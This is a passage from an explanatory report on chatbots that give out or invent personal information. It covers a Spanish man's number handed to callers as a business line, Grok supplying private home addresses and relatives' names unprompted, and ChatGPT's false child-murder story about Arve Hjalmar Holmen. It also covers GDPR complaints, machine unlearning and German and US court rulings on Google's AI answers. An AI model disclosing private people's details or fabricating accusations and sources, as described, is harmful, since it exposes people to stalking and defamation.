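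The best-documented case is that of Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose number Gemini Flash gave out for an online pharmacy. Between August and October 2026, he received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses. Pérez Colomé reports that one man wanted a used mountain bike and gave his height and budget, and that others asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo or where to take a car for cleaning. Gemini Flash had given out the number in every case Fernando could trace to a chatbot except one, in which the Russian cook had asked ChatGPT about a restaurant.

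The callers lost some privacy too. One woman thought she was writing to a clinic and sent Fernando a message that showed her name and photo and described the gynecological laser treatment she wanted. By the time he blocked her, a stranger had her medical information, even though no model had memorized or revealed it.

*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) presents two possible explanations for why the chatbots gave out Fernando's mobile number. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots are retrieving numbers from pages that associate them with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that a model may instead be generating the number without drawing on any business record.

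Fernando told Pérez Colomé that as the messages became more frequent, he began to doubt that the AI was hallucinating. Hallucination could still explain them, because models produce some errors much more often than others, as Hernández-Orallo points out. Fernando's argument would be good if models chose made-up digits evenly, since the same nine-digit Spanish mobile number would then almost never come up twice. But if one number came up in just one of every 1,000 invented answers, 50,000 such answers would send 50 customers to the same person. Models from two companies might favor the same number, since they learn from much of the same web text.

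An old listing for one company would not easily explain calls about a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant, unless the number had belonged to someone like a web designer and appeared on many clients' sites. The variety therefore seems to slightly favor the explanation that the chatbot made the number up, but the cause is still unknown.

Rueda argues that small, fast models such as Gemini Flash are more likely to make up missing information. Eight contacts can't show this, because Gemini Flash may have answered more of these questions. Size alone is also a poor predictor of hallucination, since a very small model has one of the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' tests.

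### How an outsider can investigate

A person who receives such calls usually has only a caller's screenshot. Someone with access to the same chatbot can do more:

| Check | If memorized | If retrieved | If invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again with web access off | The number often returns | The number usually disappears | A number returns, often a different one |
| Open any page the chatbot links to | There is usually no link | The page often contains the number | The page, if there is one, doesn't contain the number |
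| Search current and archived web pages | The number was online before training | The number is online now or was recently | The number may never have been online |

None of these checks is conclusive. A model can fail to repeat a memorized number because the new prompt is slightly different, and it can repeat an invented number every time. The company may also have updated the model since the first call. If a page contains the number, the chatbot could have retrieved it from there, but the model could also have memorized it from an earlier copy of the page.

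Novak's test is one of the clearer cases because ChatGPT also gave him an old address, which was in the same PDF as his old phone number. ChatGPT couldn't plausibly have invented two correct details about the same person, and it had apparently searched the web. When he asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, it gave him one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area, which shows that a search can find a genuine number and still match it to the wrong person.

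### Grok and 33 private individuals

Home addresses carry a greater risk than wrong numbers, because a stranger can turn up at the door. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the news site Futurism had given Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Doxxing means exposing someone's personal details without consent. The prompts were often just a name followed by the word "address".

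Grok gave a correct, current home address for ten of the 33, a former home address for seven others, and an accurate work address for four more. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often as a list of people with similar names, and it declined only once. These figures add up to 34, so one of them is probably rounded or two categories overlap. Without being asked, Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives, including some people's children.

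Futurism's test shows that the free web version of Grok gave out private people's addresses without anyone trying to get around its safeguards. The rate of 10 out of 33 (30%) is not a good estimate of the risk for an average American, because the sample was small and Futurism doesn't explain how it chose the names.

The evidence strongly favors retrieval. A model that made up addresses would almost never produce a correct one. Memorization could explain a few of the results, but a name alone is usually a weak prompt for extracting memorized text. Futurism's screenshots are more direct evidence. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, notes that they show a data broker credited as the source of at least some of the home addresses. If brokers' websites were the main source, xAI, which develops Grok, could have blocked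 them from Grok's searches without retraining the model.

xAI didn't respond to Futurism. Its terms of service prohibited "violating a person's privacy", and Grok's model card described filters against harmful requests, but it didn't specifically list requests for personal information among them.

### Whether scattered public information is private

One defense of Grok is that it only repeated what was already online. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that people-search databases generally don't violate US federal privacy law. Meta made a similar point when it said Gray's number was publicly available.

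Novak makes this argument from history, noting that American cities used to give every home a phone book listing nearly everyone's number and address, and that people thought this was extremely normal. Novak concludes that expectations have changed and that privacy is "ultimately a social construct", but not that today's expectations are wrong.

Sherman argues that collecting public records and putting them online changes the risk even if every fact was already public. To find someone's address in a paper record, a stranger had to know roughly where the person lived, go to a government building, request the file and perhaps wait for it. A data broker digitizes the record, links it to a name and sells it for a few dollars or less. The stranger then needs only the name, and perhaps an approximate age to tell one Jane Doe from another. Abusers have used such services for decades to find people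 and stalk, assault or kill them.

Pointing to the phone book is a good reply to the claim that addresses are secret by nature, but it doesn't really answer Sherman. A phone book covered one area, so the reader had to know where to look. Some of Grok's answers also listed a person's employer, previous addresses and children, which a phone book didn't.

A better objection to Sherman's argument is that brokers had removed most of these obstacles before chatbots arrived. Sherman accepts that brokers are to blame for selling the data and that people can find the brokers through an ordinary search engine, so the question is how much a chatbot adds. Harrison Dupré thinks it adds a lot, because people-search sites are cluttered and Grok seemed very good at comparing their records with social media profiles and school records. Neither article measured how much time this saves. Yael Eiger, a doctoral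 student at the University of Washington, is working with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva to investigate how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. Guo's article covered their work, which the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) described as ongoing in May.

Chatbots probably shouldn't treat all contact details the same way. Gray put his number on a business website so that customers could call him, and the main problem was that the assistant gave it to a railway passenger. But giving out a private person's home address could cause severe harm, even if it saves a stalker only half an hour, and most people with a good reason to get in touch can use another route.

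### Refusals

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to give out addresses when Futurism tried similar prompts. Sherman then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused, but this was an easy test because the question didn't name anyone they could look up.

After refusing, both chatbots also told Sherman where else to look for an address when he asked. Gemini named four people-search websites and described what they offered. ChatGPT at first mentioned such services only as a category, but listed ten by name when he asked for them. Both warned about harassment. A search engine would have provided the same names, so the extra danger is modest, but a user who had been refused needed only one or two more questions to find a broker.

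Grok was more restrictive in Novak's May 2026 test, refusing to give him his own number even after he insisted that it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT, which had refused requests from Futurism and Sherman, answered Novak's. These results show that a chatbot's refusal in one test is weak evidence that it will refuse in the next. They don't show that xAI fixed the problem or that OpenAI's safeguards got worse, because the three tests used different questions and probably different versions of the models.

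Some refusals were incomplete. Perplexity withheld Novak's phone number and masked his email address but gave out his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini wouldn't give his number when he entered his name and asked for it, but it identified him when he entered a number he shares freely and asked whose it was. The other chatbots wouldn't answer that question.

Refusing every request for contact details would make chatbots less useful. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written rules for their behavior, gives the example of a user in Toronto asking for the mayor's phone number and email. A model should answer that request but refuse if the user asks for her personal cell phone number. A model can usually tell the two requests apart by their wording.

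In cases like Gray's and Fernando's, the users made a legitimate request for a business's number, so a rule against revealing private numbers would give the model no reason to refuse. To prevent the mistake, the chatbot would have to check the number against the business's official website, or give no number if it couldn't find one. This would also catch invented numbers, but not outdated ones that the business had failed to correct. It could also stop some of the fake support numbers that scammers plant online.

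### Removal requests

Google's "Results about you" tool helps people remove their contact details from its search results. Wong (2026) says in *Stay in control of your personal information online* that more than 10 million people have used it. Removing a search result makes a page harder to find but doesn't delete the page or change a model's weights.

A Google spokesperson told Cuthbertson that the company also has safeguards and removal tools for its AI search features. The spokesperson said Google reviews every request and acts when it can verify that the content appeared and violated its policies. Verification may be difficult when a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, and the person getting the calls has usually never seen the original answer.

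The Reddit user had sent Google a formal privacy request to block the number from its models' answers, and reported getting no reply while the calls continued. The request was sensible because such a filter would work whether the model had memorized, retrieved or invented the number, so Google wouldn't need to find out which. The filter would have to recognize the number with different spacing or a country code, and Google would have to keep the number on file to block it. It also wouldn't affect other companies' chatbots, so Fernando would have needed to ask both Google and OpenAI. European law gives people like him rights to correction and erasure, but those rights are harder to apply to a model than to a web page.

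## The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, tried to use those rights after he asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to murder a third. It said that the two boys were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

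noyb (2025), a privacy organization based in Vienna, quotes the whole answer in the complaint it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. According to noyb, nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim really is his home town, and he really does have three sons. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the gap between his own sons.

noyb looked in newspaper archives for a real crime that could explain the answer and found nothing, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. In an earlier case the explanation was easier to see. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls that ChatGPT described a longtime court reporter as a criminal, apparently because it mixed him up with the cases he had written about.

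### True details in a false story

An acquaintance of Holmen might know his home town and how many children he had. If ChatGPT got both right, that person could reasonably conclude that it had a real source about him and believe the rest, even though those details are not evidence of a murder. The true details also make it harder to dismiss the story as one about another man with the same name. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen says he is most afraid that someone could read the answer and believe it, because some people think there is "no smoke without fire".

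Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the true details came from. ChatGPT may have memorized them from a web page, but it may also have produced them by chance. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and a Norwegian name is enough to suggest it. Getting the three sons right by chance is less likely. However, if a million people asked ChatGPT about themselves and one in 10,000 got a match this good by chance, that would be 100 people, and they would be more likely to complain than people whose answers were wrong in every detail.

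If ChatGPT had memorized the details about Holmen's family, it leaked real information. Even if it guessed them, it attached a murder conviction to a man whom readers could identify. Its answer is personal data in either case, because the definition in EU law includes false information, so noyb didn't need to prove memorization. noyb also didn't need to show that anyone else had read the story. A lawyer told Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, that having to show this could be an obstacle in a defamation case.

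### The rights noyb relies on

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must keep the personal data it processes accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 15 gives people a right of access, so they can ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. They can have false data corrected under Article 16 and, in certain circumstances, have data erased under Article 17.

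noyb had already tested these rights in April 2024 with a much less dramatic mistake. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who told Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it said this was impossible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would have blocked everything else about him too. noyb also complained that OpenAI had failed to disclose what data it processed about him or where the data came from.

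Holmen got only a template reply when he contacted OpenAI. The company's published terms warn that an answer may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb reads this as admitting that ChatGPT cannot comply with the accuracy rule. That goes a little too far, because the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. But a task force set up by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, found that a warning is not enough. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes its conclusion that OpenAI's measures to avoid misunderstandings did not satisfy the accuracy principle. Much of Holmen's case therefore depends on what else OpenAI could reasonably do.

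Another person's complaint gives a better idea of what OpenAI can look up. In June 2023, this person asked for a copy of all their personal data that OpenAI used for training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person, so it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about someone. OpenAI did not find this person's email address. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training.

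The commission closed the case when the person, who had earlier said they were dissatisfied, did not reply to its last letter. A similar search would not help Holmen much, because it could miss pages that mention only his name, and the murder story was probably not in the training data.

### Where the complaints stand

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company based in the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main office there. For OpenAI, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Irish office mostly handled sales and had no real power over the model, but this did not work. noyb's case page named the Irish commission as lead authority in June 2025 and still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026.

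Schrems's complaint also ended up in Ireland. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, the Austrian regulator first tried to get the two sides to settle, then decided in September 2024 that the case was not for Austria alone to handle. The Irish commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending in December 2025, and there is no public sign of a decision since then.

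Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted much faster. In March 2023, after a data breach, it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. It found that the Garante should have handed over the case when the Irish commission became OpenAI's lead regulator on February 15, 2024.

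The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) predicts that the Irish commission will take up the allegations. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars' critical analysis of the judgment, questions whether Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If it has none, no regulator could punish what the company did when it launched ChatGPT.

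This gap should be less of a problem for noyb, which filed both complaints after February 2024. The Italian fine would not have settled them anyway, because the Garante based it on the data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, age checks and the lack of an information campaign, not on false answers.

### Why OpenAI cannot edit one fact

If a court's database wrongly listed Holmen as a convicted murderer, a clerk could find his record and change one field. Every later search would return the corrected entry, and nobody else's record would change.

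ChatGPT's model has no such field. The weights that produced the story about Holmen also help answer questions about other Norwegians, real murders and the city of Trondheim. The claim that Holmen killed his sons may not have existed anywhere before the model wrote it. Once it had written that he "gained attention due to a tragic event", a crime was a fairly natural continuation.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that developers cannot adjust particular weights without risking the whole model's performance. It gives the example of an experiment in which Anthropic altered how Claude represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then kept talking about the bridge even when nobody had asked about it. The experiment is weak evidence for the paper's claim because Anthropic strengthened the concept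 on purpose, but it does show that one internal change can affect answers on unrelated subjects.

### Blocking, searching, retraining and unlearning

The quickest remedy is a filter outside the model that blocks any answer containing Holmen's name. This would do him little harm, since he is a private person and few strangers have a good reason to ask about him. It would be a bad solution for Schrems because it would also block accurate information about his public work. A name filter can also block answers about other people with the same name, and miss answers that describe someone without naming him, such as "the Trondheim father who killed two of his sons".

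noyb objects that blocking only hides false data and that the GDPR applies to data inside a company as much as to data it shares. This argument is stronger for a false claim that the model memorized from a web page than for one it made up while answering. In the second case there may be no stored claim to erase, only a tendency to produce one. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a law professor's statement to Germany's federal privacy regulator, accepts that filters may sometimes protect people adequately.

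Web search seems to have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the murder story. By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could look people up online and no longer called Holmen a murderer. But the same model might still invent something when search is off. Search also works best for people with reliable pages about them. Holmen now has many because newspapers covered his complaint, but most private individuals don't have any.

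noyb argues that Holmen cannot be sure the false story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. One of its concerns is that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so the false answer could itself become training data. OpenAI could prevent that more cheaply by deleting the conversation before it trains the next model. Retraining would not guarantee a true answer either. If the old training data never contained the story, leaving it out of the new data changes nothing, and the new model could invent a different crime. It would probably also learn from the news coverage, which connects Holmen's name with child murder even though it reports that the story is false.

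Machine unlearning tries to remove information from a finished model without starting again. In one simple version, the developer adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

$$\sum_{x \in R} L(x) - \lambda \sum_{x \in F} L(x)$$

Ordinary training reduces $L(x)$, which is small when the model finds the exact words of document $x$ likely. $R$ is a set of text the model should retain, $F$ is the text it should forget, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the developer pushes the model to forget. The minus sign reverses training for $F$, making its wording less likely. The first sum is meant to protect everything else.

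This method suits a memorized phone number better than an invented murder. The developer could put ChatGPT's answer about Holmen in $F$, but the probability removed from that answer would shift to others, which might include a story about fraud. To make the model abstain, the developer also has to train it to respond that it doesn't know who Holmen is. noyb's request that OpenAI "fine-tune" the model is closer to this training than to deletion. Such training may work for the original question but fail when someone asks in another language or mentions his town instead of his full name.

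Experts disagree about how practical unlearning is. Pesch writes that it is usually laborious but not impossible, whatever AI companies claim. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, calls the methods technically immature because they can make a model worse or fail to remove information that is spread across it. Citing research from 2024, Pesch also warns that removing some people's data can make the remaining data easier to extract.

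A fact removed by unlearning may also come back. Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT that post-training had only hidden, though they did not test unlearning. A developer who applies unlearning and then tries a few prompts could conclude that a fact is gone when it is only harder to extract. For one person with an urgent problem, a filter that works today is probably more useful than a change to the weights that nobody can verify, though a developer can combine the two.

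### Whether the weights contain personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, people may be able to demand changes to the model itself, and even a company that only stores a copy has duties under the GDPR. Otherwise, people's rights apply only to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

HmbBfDI takes the second view. Its paper uses the invented name Mia Müller, which a model breaks into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these identifies anyone, and the weights only reflect how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context. The EU's Court of Justice has treated vehicle numbers and internet addresses as personal data, but those point to a particular car or device and so to a person. The authority also argues that extraction attacks take too much effort, and may be too legally doubtful, to be a realistic way of identifying people. It notes that the $200 Nasr's team spent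 on queries did not include the researchers' time and expertise or the nine terabytes of text they needed to check the results.

The token argument is not very convincing. Even if single tokens don't identify anyone, the weights can make a whole identifying sequence likely. A model that reliably completes someone's name with their phone number has stored the connection between the two. The cost argument is better, but it confuses proving that a model memorized something with using what it memorized. A researcher needs the training data to show where a phone number came from, but a stalker can call the number without that data.

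The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a general rule in either direction. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
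- someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. They should take into account the training data, how the developer released the model, the cost of identification and likely advances in technology.

This test is demanding because a low average risk is not enough to pass it. Even VaultGemma might fail, since its guarantee is weak for details that are repeated often. Pesch believes that publicly available general-purpose models fail the test, since researchers keep extracting personal data from them and a user may need only a prompt such as "Who is…". Pesch also reports, from two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne in 2025. That account is secondhand, but it suggests the 2024 paper may no longer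 reflect the authority's view.

ICLE defends a position close to Hamburg's, mainly on the basis of US law. It argues that memorization is rare and that harm arises when a model discloses something, not when its weights encode a statistical pattern. The second point is reasonable, but some of the evidence for the first is misleading. ICLE calculates a memorization rate of about 0.1% for GPT-2 by dividing the 604 passages that Carlini and colleagues confirmed as memorized by the more than 600,000 they generated. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those, so nobody knows how many of the rest were memorized. A low overall rate also doesn't lessen the harm to a person whose address appears in the output.

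The Munich Regional Court has taken a view of model weights that is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, the court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were copies under copyright law, even though the models represent them as probabilities. The ruling doesn't decide the privacy question, because the copyright claim depends on whether a model contains a work, while the GDPR applies to information that relates to an identifiable person. Famous lyrics also appear far more often in training data than most private facts do. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that weights can never contain personal data such as an address.

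The EU's planned changes to the GDPR seem unlikely to settle this soon because, as White reported, the Council wants to leave the definition of personal data unchanged.

The Irish commission could decide Holmen's complaint without first settling the dispute over what the weights contain, because the complaint is about a false answer. Pesch argues that the legal debate concentrates too much on extraction and neglects hallucinations, which can harm people who were never in the training data. Even HmbBfDI accepts in its paper that someone can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase a false answer about them. ICLE, which doesn't want regulators to treat hallucinations as leaks, puts answers that mix real information about a person with false claims, as the one about Holmen did, in a separate category closer to inaccuracy or defamation.

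## Google's AI answers in court

Holmen complained to a regulator, but people and companies can also sue over false answers. In 2026, courts in Germany and the United States ruled on several such cases against Google. On May 28, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Some had linked two related publishing companies to scams. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction.

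### How the false claims came about

Google's software finds and ranks web pages as it does for any search. For an AI Overview, a model then summarizes some of those pages in a short answer. Parts of the answer have a link icon that opens a list of pages supposed to be relevant to that part. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court that heard another case about the same feature, notes that the model writes a new text for every search, so users can't be sure of getting the same answer twice.

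On January 20, 2026, someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised against paying unjustified bills. Six days later, another search produced a different overview with the new accusation that the shop sent unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls. It also gave an unrelated company's name as another name for the shop.

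The first source for both texts was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher. None of the other linked pages connected the publishers with the companies in the overview, and a sworn statement confirmed that they had no connection.

The court didn't investigate what went wrong inside the model, but the model most likely merged pages about different companies. The law firm's article was about another business. Review sites did carry complaints about the publishers, but these concerned undelivered subscriptions and poor service. Each page may have been accurate about its own subject. A model that receives all of them together has to match each sentence to the right company, and here two of the companies had similar names. If it mixes them up, it can make a false accusation that no source contains. This differs from inventing a birthday, where the model has no information to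 work from.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German courts have long protected search engines from most claims of this kind. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that someone who causes a violation is directly liable, while a search engine that only helps people find other people's pages is indirectly liable, and only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google argued that the rule for indirect liability should apply to an AI Overview because it is just another way of displaying what is on the web.

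The Munich court disagreed. The overviews answered the question in their own words and structure, with a summary, a list of warning signs and advice. More importantly, they contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court also considered why search engines get special treatment. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned that people couldn't make sense of the internet without them, and that an operator can't investigate claims by website owners it has no contact with. Neither reason fits an overview very well, because people can still find pages through ordinary results and Google can check its own summary against the source pages without contacting anyone.

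The last reason is probably the hardest to answer. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue over a less obvious one. They couldn't sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them.

The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The publishers had already complained by letter, by email and through Google's online form. Google replied to the email that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and three weeks later it asked for more information. In the meantime, another search had produced a similar text.

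By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google argued that this meant there was no risk of repetition. The court disagreed because the algorithms could produce the old claims again and Google hadn't given a binding promise to prevent this. That seems right, since the system writes a new text each time and the disappearance of one false answer is only weak evidence that the next will be correct.

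Google won on two points. The publishers hadn't disproved the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because it found no such statement in either overview. This is a little puzzling, since the last sentence of the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, comes very close to that claim.

### Whether users can check

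At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check an answer. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it didn't remove Google's liability. German press law protects people against false headlines, even if the article corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. An overview is also complete in itself, and the ones in this case contained no notice that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

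The best available figures suggest that users often can't confirm an AI Overview's answer by checking its links. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the AI startup Oumi for the New York Times. With the Gemini 3 model, AI Overviews answered correctly 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers.

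Out of 100 answers, then, about 91 would be right, but only about 40 would be both right and supported by the links. A user who found no support for an answer would therefore have little reason to think it was wrong. Even if all nine wrong answers lacked support, so would 51 right ones, and an unsupported answer would have a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 9% for all answers.

Looking for support in the linked sources is more useful, but it takes careful reading. In the Munich case, a user who opened the first link would have found a lawyer's warning about a company that sent unexpected invoices. Someone in a hurry could easily have taken the warning as confirmation of the AI answer.

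The Decoder calculates that a 9% error rate still means millions of wrong answers every hour at Google's scale. The estimate assumes that ordinary searches are about as difficult as the test questions. Most of the wrong answers would not damage anyone's reputation. The figures predate Google's Gemini 4 models, so the current error rate may be lower.

There is some evidence that people rely on the summary alone. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI Overview appeared. This doesn't prove that people trust the overview, since some may have only wanted a simple fact, but it weakens the claim that users routinely check it.

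### The appeal and other German cases

The injunction is not final. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal, and quoted the company as saying the case was about "specific and narrow errors". No decision on the appeal appears to have been publicly reported since then.

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems write. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because the overview was not false. A Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's reputation in German law, to a claim that a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

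The Berlin ruling, four days after the one in Munich, makes this convergence look less complete. A perfume company wanted to stop Google's AI from naming its brands in answers about cheap imitations. The court ruled for Google, finding that it did not steer these answers and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's content. The Munich court had emphasized Google's influence over the same technology.

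The two rulings can be reconciled. The Berlin court applied EU trademark law, under which a company "uses" a brand only if it controls that use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The perfume answers also summarized comparisons that appeared on the linked pages, while the accusations in the Munich case went beyond their sources. A court could reasonably hold Google liable for a new false claim but not for an accurate summary of someone else's advertisement.

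In September 2026 a court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, which lets users question Google's AI directly and ask follow-up questions. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. When someone searched for his name and the German word for "suspended from duty", AI Mode attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits. As in Munich, the events appear to have been real but had happened to someone else.

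The doctor wrote to Google on August 28, the day he learned of the answer. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter on September 15 did not change its position. The court banned three versions of the text on September 24, less than four weeks after his first complaint. Holmen's complaint under data protection law had been pending for well over a year. The doctor's request to ban particular statements was also smaller than noyb's demand for changes to the model.

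The Aachen court remarked that if Google had checked the doctor's objections with its own AI, this would have shown that the statements were false. This is not a very good test, because language models often agree with a user's objection even when it is wrong, so a real criminal could use the same method to have an accurate answer removed. The Munich court suggested comparing the answer with its sources, which is better because a complaint doesn't change the sources.

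### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, claims that Google's AI invented accusations against him. A court in Delaware refused to dismiss his lawsuit on July 24, 2026. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says the AI made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a shooting and participation in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, as well as claims that he has a criminal record. Starbuck says the AI also made up its sources. Google doesn't claim that any of the statements are true.

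Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown "publication", which in defamation law means that someone other than the victim received the statement. He had mentioned his children, colleagues and two unnamed people who asked him about accusations they had seen. He also claimed, based on what he said was the AI's own output, that Google's AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this one answer from a system he described as constantly wrong. The objection is a good one, because a language model doesn't normally have access to records of other users' conversations and can easily make up a detail like a seven-digit number. Adams accepted the allegation anyway, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor.

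The second dispute was about "actual malice". In US law, a public figure must prove this by showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove it about the people in the company who were responsible for the statement. This rule is hard to apply to AI because no employee wrote the statement or knew about it beforehand. Adams notes that there is little case law on the question.

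Starbuck again cited the AI's output, this time an alleged admission that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. This is also weak evidence, since a model can't normally determine its developers' intentions from its weights, and a leading question can easily produce a confession. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence.

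His complaints to Google are more important. He says that he publicly alerted the company in December 2023 and February 2024 to false statements by Bard, an earlier chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. An employee contacted him but later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. He may have a serious case if the letters identified the same accusations, and if the people responsible read the letters and could have stopped the AI from repeating the accusations. But neither side gave the court the letters, so Adams didn't know what was in them.

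The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence. It leaves open whether the AI gave those answers to anyone else, whether Google's employees acted with malice and whether Google owes him money. It also doesn't settle whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the sake of argument that it can. The standard at trial will be much higher, since he will have to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence.

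### What a general warning changes

Many AI products carry a warning that answers may be wrong. Google argued that its warnings defeated Starbuck's case because no reasonable person would rely on an answer after reading one, and because a company that warns its users is not acting with malice. Adams declined to decide either point because the court had no evidence of the warnings' wording or of which users had seen them.

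Google based these arguments on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favor in May 2025. Adams explains that the Georgia court had much more evidence, including an expert's unchallenged testimony. OpenAI had shown that users received warnings, and the circumstances did not support the claim that a reasonable reader could have believed the false answer. Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court rejected this argument because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

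The distinction between general and specific knowledge is sensible. Every developer knows its model will sometimes be wrong. If that knowledge alone amounted to malice, a company that measured its model's errors and told the public about them would be worse off in court than one that never measured them. That would give developers a reason to test and disclose less.

But *Walters* does not make a warning a complete defense. The outcome also depended on Walters's lack of other evidence, and Starbuck says he told Google about the problem in advance. A general warning is not an adequate response to a specific and credible complaint, because it is at most evidence that the company expected errors of this kind, and the company has now been told where to find one.

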